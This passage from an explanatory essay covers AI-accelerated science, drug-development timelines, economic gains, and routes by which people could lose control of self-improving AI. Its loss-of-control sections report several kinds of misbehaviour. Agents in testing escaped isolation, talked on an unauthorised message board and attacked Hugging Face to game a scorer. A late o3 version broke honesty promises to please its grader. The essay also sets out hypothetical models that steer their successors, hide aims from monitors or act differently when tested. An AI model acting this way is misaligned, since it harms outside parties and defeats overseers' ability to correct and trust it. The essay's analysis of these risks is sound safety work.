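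The agent missed only one problem, in which it had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. This resembles explaining puzzling data, although the wording was tricky and a single problem proves little. In the other 49, people had already chosen a theory, found an interesting question and turned it into a calculation. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents asked to suggest new problems focus too much on dull details, and agents are poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is just as interesting. As of October, agents working alone had made a notable breakthrough in mathematics but not in theoretical physics.

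The third result came in November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets in the body, as many drugs do. Specialised biology models then worked out the sequence of building blocks for each protein and helped choose which designs to test. A company called Onava made the proteins and tested them in a laboratory.

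Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound their target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. The comparison is rough because some targets are much harder than others. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one of OpenAI's targets and only one for another. An 11% success rate is still useful, because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs and needs only a few good ones. When the models redesigned the binding loops of existing antibody fragments, 70% of the 182 new versions bound. Binding is an early step towards a drug, which must also avoid binding to other molecules, remain stable, have the intended effect and be safe.

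Together, these results are good evidence that general AI skills carry over to other sciences when people have defined the problem. They are much weaker evidence that AI could run a whole field, because people chose the goal each time. A computer could check the proof and the calculations, but the protein designs needed physical tests, and better AI wouldn't make those tests as fast as checking a proof.

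### What faster thinking does not shorten

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the first research to patients. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says a candidate typically spends 7 to 8 of those years in the regulatory pipeline, in both the United States and Europe. That leaves two to eight years for the earlier work. The table shows what would happen if AI made all of that work instant. Its outer columns combine these figures to give the smallest and largest possible savings.

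| | Smallest saving | Middle case | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time today | 10 years | 12.5 years | 15 years |
| Work before the pipeline | 2 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| Time in the pipeline | 8 years | 7.5 years | 7 years |
| Share of the total that would remain | 80% | 60% | 47% |
| Total if the pipeline also took half as long | 4 years | 3.75 years | 3.5 years |

Instant discovery would therefore make drug development between 1.25 and 2.1 times as fast, which is another case of Amdahl's law. The actual speedup would be smaller, because the earlier work includes tests on cells and animals, which take time however good the AI is.

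These figures are hard to reconcile with the early end of Amodei's forecast. If a drug spends 7.5 years in the pipeline, it would have to have entered by early 2024 to reach patients within five years, by September 2031. Curing most major diseases by then would therefore require much faster trials, unless "cure" means finding a treatment rather than getting it to patients. Ten years is possible under present rules, but only if AI finds most of the cures in the next two or three years, since a drug would have to enter the pipeline by early 2029 to reach patients by September 2036.

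Amodei expects trials to get faster. Trials of drugs with larger effects need fewer patients, and the number required falls roughly with the square of the effect. If a trial needs 1,000 people to detect a certain benefit, it needs only about 250 to detect one twice as large. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however few people take part.

One way round this is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that predicts the outcome doctors care about. Amodei considers these especially important for ageing and for diseases that destroy brain cells. He also wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before AI predictions could replace some animal tests, or data on other patients could replace part of a trial's comparison group. He warns that without reform, AI will "simply jam or overload this system".

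His proposal to set these standards early is sensible, because regulators could then adopt the new methods as soon as they work. He also wants agencies to drop "excessive skepticism" towards new treatments, which is riskier. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval, so scepticism has usually been justified. AI might improve those odds, but regulators would first need to spend years comparing its predictions with the results of real trials. Even then, no trial can quickly show the effects of taking a drug for decades.

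AI could improve medicine a great deal even if each drug took almost as long to develop as before. If three candidates in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs. If AI also supplied three times as many candidates of that quality, and hospitals and regulators could handle them, there would be nine times as many drugs. Patients would still wait years for the first of these, but new ones would then arrive much more often.

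Delays of this kind exist outside medicine too. A design for a better power station doesn't supply electricity until someone gets permission, buys the parts and builds the station. Robots could do some of the building faster, but someone would first have to build factories to make the robots. A physicist with a new theory may need a new telescope or particle accelerator to test it. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution, or "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". People may also refuse to use what AI discovers, such as a new vaccine, if they don't trust it.

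### Does the world need a closed loop to gain this?

Most of the benefit may not depend on full recursive self-improvement. People directed all three of the year's scientific results, and the physics calculations needed only a model that anyone could already pay to use. Scientists have barely begun to use such models, so discoveries would keep coming even if AI stopped improving. The models would also keep improving if people continued to direct AI research. In the same essay as his forecast about disease, Amodei says that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He wants companies to make models more capable at a slower pace, and says progress "will still seem fast".

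Drug development takes years, so having people approve each new AI model might lengthen it only modestly. Suppose each approval took a month, and a new drug depended on the sixth successive model. The drug would arrive six months later than it would have without people involved. Those six months would matter greatly to someone who is ill, which is one argument against slowing AI down. But in this example, people's involvement would delay the drug without preventing it.

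The most valuable discoveries may be beyond today's models and the people who direct them. If nobody understands a disease well enough to know what to look for, running more agents on familiar ideas may not help. And if AI could pursue thousands of research programmes at once, the few experts able to direct them could become a severe bottleneck. Full recursive self-improvement might produce AI that supplied the missing ideas, or that simulated the human body well enough to make some trials unnecessary. Skipping those trials would shorten drug development in a way that faster discovery alone can't. Anthropic thinks such a process could bring many of the benefits described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, "quickly in some domains".

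The first answer is stronger for the next ten years or so. The case for a closed loop assumes that AI would keep getting much better without people and that human direction would otherwise hold science back. Neither is certain. A good simulation of the body would also need biological data that nobody has collected yet. The second answer becomes stronger over several decades, when the easier discoveries may have run out.

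### Who would gain

The physics problems cost a few dollars each, which almost any university could afford. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the text the agents wrote while working on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. These costs usually fall as AI becomes more efficient, but outsiders also couldn't buy access to the model OpenAI used.

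This would change who can do science. Theoretical physics has always been cheaper than experimental work. Chandra and colleagues say this has had an equalising effect, and they worry that harder problems will now favour those with more resources. AI companies could also compete with their own customers. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent months putting drafts on related problems into OpenAI's tools before the company announced its proof. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw these drafts, but it can't rule out that de-identified data derived from them helped improve its models. Researchers who fear losing credit may keep their best ideas away from the strongest AI.

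People may also learn less from the discoveries. The mathematician Terence Tao told Metz that using AI to solve problems is like having machines lift weights for you at the gym. The physics problems used to make good first projects for new researchers, but an agent can now finish one for a few dollars. If universities don't find other ways to train people, fewer will be able to judge what AI produces or choose what it should work on next.

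For most people, the effect on their income is a larger question. Workers share in economic growth mainly through wages. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and half goes to workers as pay. If AI doubles output but reduces the workers' share to a fifth, they receive 40 units instead of 50. Cheaper goods and better medicine could still leave many workers better off, but only if they could afford them.

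Amodei fears that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". To slow the loss of jobs, he proposes insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would support long-term payments to a large part of the workforce, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also suggests universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments of their own.

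Growth could make such payments affordable, but only if governments could tax the profits. That would be easier for the United States, where several of the largest AI companies are based, than for a country that bought AI from abroad and lost jobs to it. People would also depend on political decisions for income they had once earned, and they would have less bargaining power if employers no longer needed their work.

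Anthropic admits in its essay that it can't say what would happen in an economy where people's work can no longer compete. It writes that a self-improving model could come to dominate that economy. The company's forecasts of scientific progress therefore don't show how much of the gain most people would receive.

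## How people could lose control

People have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer correct, stop or replace it. The AI doesn't have to hate people for this to happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that badly specified goals, unexpected behaviour in new situations and organisations with bad incentives can all cause serious harm without malice. The paper also distinguishes between disasters that people recover from and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the future and has no realistic way to regain it. People who are permanently disempowered could still be alive and prosperous.

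Today's models are occasionally misaligned. Anthropic warned in June that these rare cases "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

### How a small flaw could grow

Suppose a company lets a model build its own successor, and the model does nearly everything its developers want but slightly prefers work that looks good to work that is good. The model writes much of the training data, including reports that sound more certain than the evidence allows. It also grades the successor's answers during reinforcement learning and gives confident reports higher marks. The tests it writes don't check for overconfidence because the model doesn't count that as a fault. The successor learns the same preference from the data and the grading, and it passes every test.

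People still check the work, but the successor produces several times as much, so they read a smaller share of it and rely more on AI-written summaries. A few generations later, the preference affects more tasks and takes subtler forms. Someone notices that research results keep failing to hold up and asks the current model to find out why. The model gives a convincing explanation and a fix that passes its own tests. By then the company may depend too heavily on its newest models to go back to an older one, or nobody may know which older model was free of the fault.

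People could break this chain in several places, for example by writing the tests themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that each step in such a scenario needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step doesn't establish the others.

Unlike the models in this example, a model with an aim of its own might try to influence its successor. It could choose data that would give its successor the same aim, or weaken a test that would reveal that aim. It could also respond to countermeasures, for instance by behaving well whenever it suspected it was being tested. To succeed, it would have to hide its actions from monitors and understand training well enough to steer it.

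People could also lose control through speed alone. Suppose a new model arrives every week and people need a month to study one. By the time they finish, the company has replaced that model four times. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt it. Knowing whether the gap is growing isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous, because safeguards may have had a margin to spare, and even a constant gap may be unsafe. There is also no agreed unit for measuring either side of the gap.

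| Route | What goes wrong | Does a model have to intend it? | A safeguard aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited flaw | A model passes on a fault through data, rewards or tests | No | Data, graders and tests from independent sources |
| Deliberate shaping | A model steers its successor towards its own aims | Yes | Monitoring it can't predict, and limits on its access |
| Speed | New models arrive before people understand the old ones | No | Time between generations |

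### Adding up the failures

Even a small failure rate compounds over many generations. Suppose each generation has a 98% chance of keeping the intended aims if the one before it had them, and that lost aims are never recovered. The chance that the aims survive *n* generations is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten generations and 36% after 50.

Suppose checks catch nine in ten failures, and developers respond to each one by training a replacement that has the intended aims. The failure rate then falls from 2% to 0.2% per generation, and the chance of keeping those aims for 50 generations rises to about 90%.

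Nobody has measured the 98%, and the result changes a lot with the other assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that generation 50 has the intended aims |
|---|---|
| No checks | 36% |
| Checks catch nine failures in ten | 90% |
| Two independent checks, each catching nine in ten | 99% |
| Checks catch nine in ten at first, declining steadily to none | 57% |
| No checks, but each later generation has a one-in-ten chance of regaining lost aims | 83% |
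| No checks, and the failure rate falls by 5% of its value each generation | 69% |
| No checks, and the failure rate rises by 5% of its value each generation | 1% |

The 99% figure assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both are versions of the same model and miss the same faults, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 90%. Rejecting a faulty model helps only if developers then fix the fault. If they instead train the model until it passes, they may teach it to pass the check without fixing the fault, and the chance then falls back towards 36%.

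Successors also don't have to take their aims from the previous model. A company could train every generation on the same human-written account of how it should behave, like photocopying the original each time instead of the latest copy. If each generation had a 98% chance of acquiring the right aims, whatever its predecessor was like, the fiftieth would also have a 98% chance. There would still be a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 had gone wrong, and that model could cause a disaster if it were powerful and nobody stopped it.

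The calculation treats aims as either kept or lost, but they might shift a little at a time. If the aims shift one unit in a random direction with each generation, many of the shifts cancel out, and the fiftieth generation is typically about seven units from the start (the square root of 50). If training pushes every one-unit shift in the same direction, the fiftieth generation is 50 units away. A weak but steady pressure from training could matter more than much larger random errors.

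*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a small language model set its own rewards, without being given any criteria, while it answered questions that were mostly about itself. All 60 runs began with the same model and prompts, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist, and another praised its own answer as worthy of top marks. A company wouldn't train a frontier model this way, but the experiment shows how far a model can drift when nothing outside it determines what counts as good.

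### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor could inherit a trait that nobody can see in its training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, which never mentioned cats, and the student sometimes picked up the obsession. The effect appeared reliably in versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model.

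This could happen even if people read the training data and removed anything suspicious. But it may not apply to a true successor, because the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same initial network, and a successor may be a new network trained from scratch. The 2026 paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, training all the weights might not produce the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the GPT results have the same cause.

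In a study closer to commercial practice, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained on example answers but not with reinforcement learning. The model had some unwanted traits that other models lacked, including confusion about the date and a willingness to use blackmail in a highly contrived test. Engels and Nanda traced both largely to the teacher model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another model's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not.

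That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to clean a successor's data by filtering it. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples carry the traits, and hidden transfer of the kind Cloud and colleagues found is only one of their seven possible explanations. Some examples may contain mild versions of the behaviour that filters miss.

A trait can also change as it passes from one model to another. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the teachers' traits included the related colours red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. Early in training the students shifted in broadly similar ways, but later a related colour could overtake the teacher's own and stay ahead. An auditor who tested a successor only for its predecessor's exact fault might therefore miss a closely related one.

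A model that builds its successor would probably also grade it, so it could pass on faults through its grades as well as through training data. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies traits that pass through a judge's scores alone. In one set of runs, the relationship between the judge's scores and the trait reversed partway through, yet the trait still passed to the student. These are small effects in small models, and a preference between two animals is very different from a plan to escape human control. Still, people couldn't find a fault passed on through grades by reading the successor's training data.

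### Models that work for the grader

A model can do what its developers want for the wrong reason. One model might tell the truth because it aims to be honest, and another because it expects the grader to reward honesty. They behave the same way until the grader rewards something else.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it could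 keep an explicit promise to be honest or break it to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, whereas a model that simply valued keeping its word would have behaved the same way in both cases. On 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to influence the model more as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the balance between them changed comparatively little. This suggests the model was becoming more responsive to graders in particular, not just to anything it read.

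A model that has learned to produce whatever its grader scores highly will tend to pass any later alignment test, because those tests are graded too. Training it to behave better may only teach it more about what graders reward. If its predecessor does the grading, the successor learns to produce what the predecessor rewards, even if people intended something else.

The study doesn't show that released models behave like this, since companies add safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried a similar experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the model's size or the kind of training. If so, developers might be able to avoid it.

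Researchers are starting to explain why such traits spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics: a behaviour spreads according to how common it already is and how much advantage it brings. For each batch of training, it gives

change in tendency = learning constant × frequency × average reward advantage

This rule gives the same push to a behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts and has an advantage of 0.2 as to one that appears in 2% and has an advantage of 1. A related equation, with its constant fitted to a single run, predicted reward gains across 318 training runs, and the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The same approach predicted how well changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

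The rule also suggests why training on many kinds of task could favour models that work out what the grader rewards. Suppose a trick that works on only one task appears in 10% of attempts at that task, while working out what the grader rewards appears in 0.1% of attempts at every task and earns the same reward. With ten equally common tasks, training reinforces the trick ten times as much as the general strategy. With 100 tasks it reinforces the two equally, and with 1,000 it reinforces the general strategy ten times as much as any single trick.

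*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to show that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. This steady pressure would accumulate over generations. That would be awkward for developers, because varied training is one of the usual ways to make a model more capable and stop it relying on narrow tricks.

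### The incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack either company. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

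METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' reasoning and found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the software scoring their test worked so that they could trick it, and that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training had then reinforced it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

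Many agents already had an answer that would have earned points, but they wrongly believed the scorer would reject it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days and gained nothing from it. A model that aims for a high score can therefore do damage even when it misunderstands how it is scored.

OpenAI was also slow to correct the problem. One of its teams had seen some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. They repaired the affected system and resumed the tests, and agents soon set up a new message board. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on July 20, about eight weeks after the first sighting. It then isolated the main model's weights and delayed training runs, so people regained control.

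These agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster at a company that trains frontier models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Although none of the agents was building a successor, their access makes the incident relevant to whether agents that build successors would stay within their limits.

Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development. The other was that self-improvement might advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident supports his concern about coordination and persistence, but we can't tell from it how much more capable the agents would need to be to cause a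 catastrophe.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the "motives" behind them, The Decoder reported. It had already documented dozens of cases across the major companies. METR's president told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

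### Can people still find the fault?

Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

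Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, human review would have taken about 380 working years. The wider search found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring, but it looked for signs of one particular problem and depended on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another. In a fast closed loop, a fault that took seven months to find might have been passed to several generations of models by then.

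Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. One of its arguments is that earlier Anthropic models didn't turn out to have it. That is sensible evidence while people build each model in roughly the same way, but it would count for less if AI began choosing training methods that people hadn't tried.

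The report lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their behaviour might change suddenly as they get larger. Test recognition is already a practical problem, as OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment tests. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which may catch errors but isn't independent evidence about Claude.

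Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report's argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

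The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. The review's reasoning matters more here than its verdict, because the verdict depends mostly on a limit that self-improvement would remove. A low risk from the July models is therefore little reason to expect a low risk from their successors, unless alignment and safeguards also improve.

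In principle, people could look inside a model instead of relying on its behaviour. Interpretability research tries to do this by studying how a network's internal activity produces what it does. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, so the team would shift its focus to safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

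Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text are improving, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on them. The team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence, but they could still be a valuable second check because they may catch faults that don't show in behaviour. In the earlier calculation, a tool that catches only half the failures other checks miss would raise the chance of keeping the aims for 50 generations from 90% to 95%.

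### How AI could keep its successors safe

One argument against compounding failure is that people already make mistakes that a well-aligned AI system might avoid. People designed the training that reinforced cheating at OpenAI, and they missed the signs for weeks. A well-aligned system might design better training, read every transcript and test each successor in thousands of situations that no human team would have time to create.

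It could also do alignment research much faster than people. Claude agents have already found ways to reduce specific faults in other models, including one more capable than themselves. If each generation helped make the next one safer, the failure rate would fall. Anthropic thinks models may "discover and implement novel solutions".

Inheritance can also work in people's favour. Engels and Nanda note that once developers have given a teacher model a desirable behaviour, passing it on becomes easier. Some evidence also suggests that good traits spread from one kind of situation to another. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. On one small open model, the training improved behaviour in areas it hadn't covered and made the model harder to corrupt with hostile instructions.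 The results were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

An automated process can also guard against gradual decline. Zheng and colleagues require each new version in their safety loop to become safer while keeping its general abilities close to those of the original model. If the rule instead allowed a 1% loss from the previous version, 50 rounds could remove about 40% of an ability. A limit measured from the original would stop the decline early. If no candidate passes, the loop ends and the existing model stays in place. The tests measure resistance to harmful requests, not a model's aims, but a company could apply the same rule to better tests if it had them.

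A good enough model might recommend stopping. Anthropic says models could be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they had not solved the problem. Money, status and competition with rivals push people at an AI company to continue. A model that cared more about a safe result might give franker advice and could explain which experiment convinced it that the next step was too dangerous. The company would still need to follow that advice or have already given the model the authority to stop development.

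This is a plausible route to safety, and perhaps the only one that could keep up with a very fast closed loop. But it has to start with a trustworthy model, and people need some way to recognise one. A model that optimises for the grader's approval would produce alignment research that looked convincing, and people are least able to judge such research when it goes beyond what they know. Anthropic says that people may be unable to build the tools they would need to know whether alignment was improving or getting worse, which in the earlier table is the difference between 69% and 1%.

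### Christiano's warning and Amodei's answer

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the Forbes Australia report on the event, *'Sock puppets'*, he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

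Later that month, Amodei wrote that people could never reduce the risks of AI to zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong.

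These views are less opposed than they sound, because Christiano was forecasting what is likely to happen and Amodei was describing what good choices could achieve. Someone could believe both that careful development would make the risk very small and that companies won't be careful enough. Amodei's warning about an internet takeover within a year shows that he doesn't think the industry is safe on its present course.

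The evidence on training currently favours Christiano's diagnosis. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 followed its grader rather than its developers, and OpenAI found that its training had reinforced cheating. Neither result shows that models are close to taking over, or that the problem can't be fixed. The replication on Olmo 3 failed, and researchers have successfully predicted how rewards suppress misbehaviour. Both results suggest that developers may have more control over these traits than Christiano fears.

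Lindsey's update partly supports Amodei on looking inside models. The tools for doing so are already useful, but they can't yet do everything his argument requires. OpenAI did delay its training, but only after its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic has since delayed a model without an incident forcing it to.

Further tests could narrow the disagreement. Companies could repeat the experiment with invented documents on each new frontier model after its full safety training, and have an outside group choose the tasks. If the grader's influence shrank from one generation to the next while the models grew more capable, Amodei's optimism would look much better founded. Companies could also plant known faults in a model, let it help build a successor, and count how many the usual checks caught. The results would begin to replace the invented 98% and nine-in-ten figures with measured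 ones.

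## Whether and how to slow the process

A company racing its rivals has little time to test a new model for inherited faults. By September 2026, AI executives and researchers increasingly thought they couldn't safely slow the race by themselves, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). They wanted governments and rivals to agree on restraint for everyone. Anthropic had said in June that the industry needed a "brake pedal", as Isidore (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*. Fist and Khan describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

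These are requests for the ability to slow down. People who want that ability still disagree about when to use it, how much to slow down and who should decide.

### Slow down, stop or let governments decide

Amodei wants to slow AI development but not pause it. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI could do so much good, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and Amodei argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

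Amodei's plan also depends on Anthropic staying near the front. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence isn't worth the speedup, because Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low and it could set an example from second place.

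The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. If he is right, Amodei's extra year or two would be far too short.

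Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if nobody else does. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who can't tell where the edge is should stop instead of just slowing down. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. If Anthropic stopped alone, however, other companies could hire its staff and carry on, so the direct delay might be short. The case for stopping alone therefore depends heavily on its second aim, raising awareness. A leading company that gave up its business over the danger might persuade governments that another essay would not.

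OpenAI wants democratic governments to set the rules for AI. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reported early signs that AI was speeding up its own development and proposed a federal framework for the United States. The framework would build on state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026). Days later, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed.

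OpenAI has since become more specific. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that safety standards should take priority if they conflict with faster progress. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. One goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* is to find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop.

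On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Capping capability is a stronger measure than Amodei's limit on the speed of progress, but regulators would need a reliable way to measure how far a model exceeds people, and models are already outgrowing the existing tests.

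Until governments act, OpenAI's position also leaves OpenAI to judge for itself when a risk is unacceptable, and the company is still building an automated researcher.

### What the speed limit would do

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for American law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

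The remaining principle is a speed limit: a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself.

The wait forbids only one use of the new model. Under Anthropic's version, staff can't have the model design experiments or write training code meant to make its successors more capable for the first 14 days. They can use it for safety and security work from the first day, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. They can also keep using older models for research that makes AI more capable.

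Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. In AI development, the chain reaction would be each finished model immediately starting work on a better one. The reproduction-number model of AI research gives a rough idea of how much a wait could slow this. Suppose a small advantage can grow to at most 1.5 times its size from one system to the next. The table shows the most it could grow in a year, counting 14 days as half a month.

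| Time between systems without a wait | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.3 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 130 times | 26 times | 5.1 times | 3.4 times |

A required wait between new systems makes little difference while they arrive every six months, but a large one if they start arriving every month. That is a good property for a speed limit, because it interferes least when progress is slow and people have time to react anyway.

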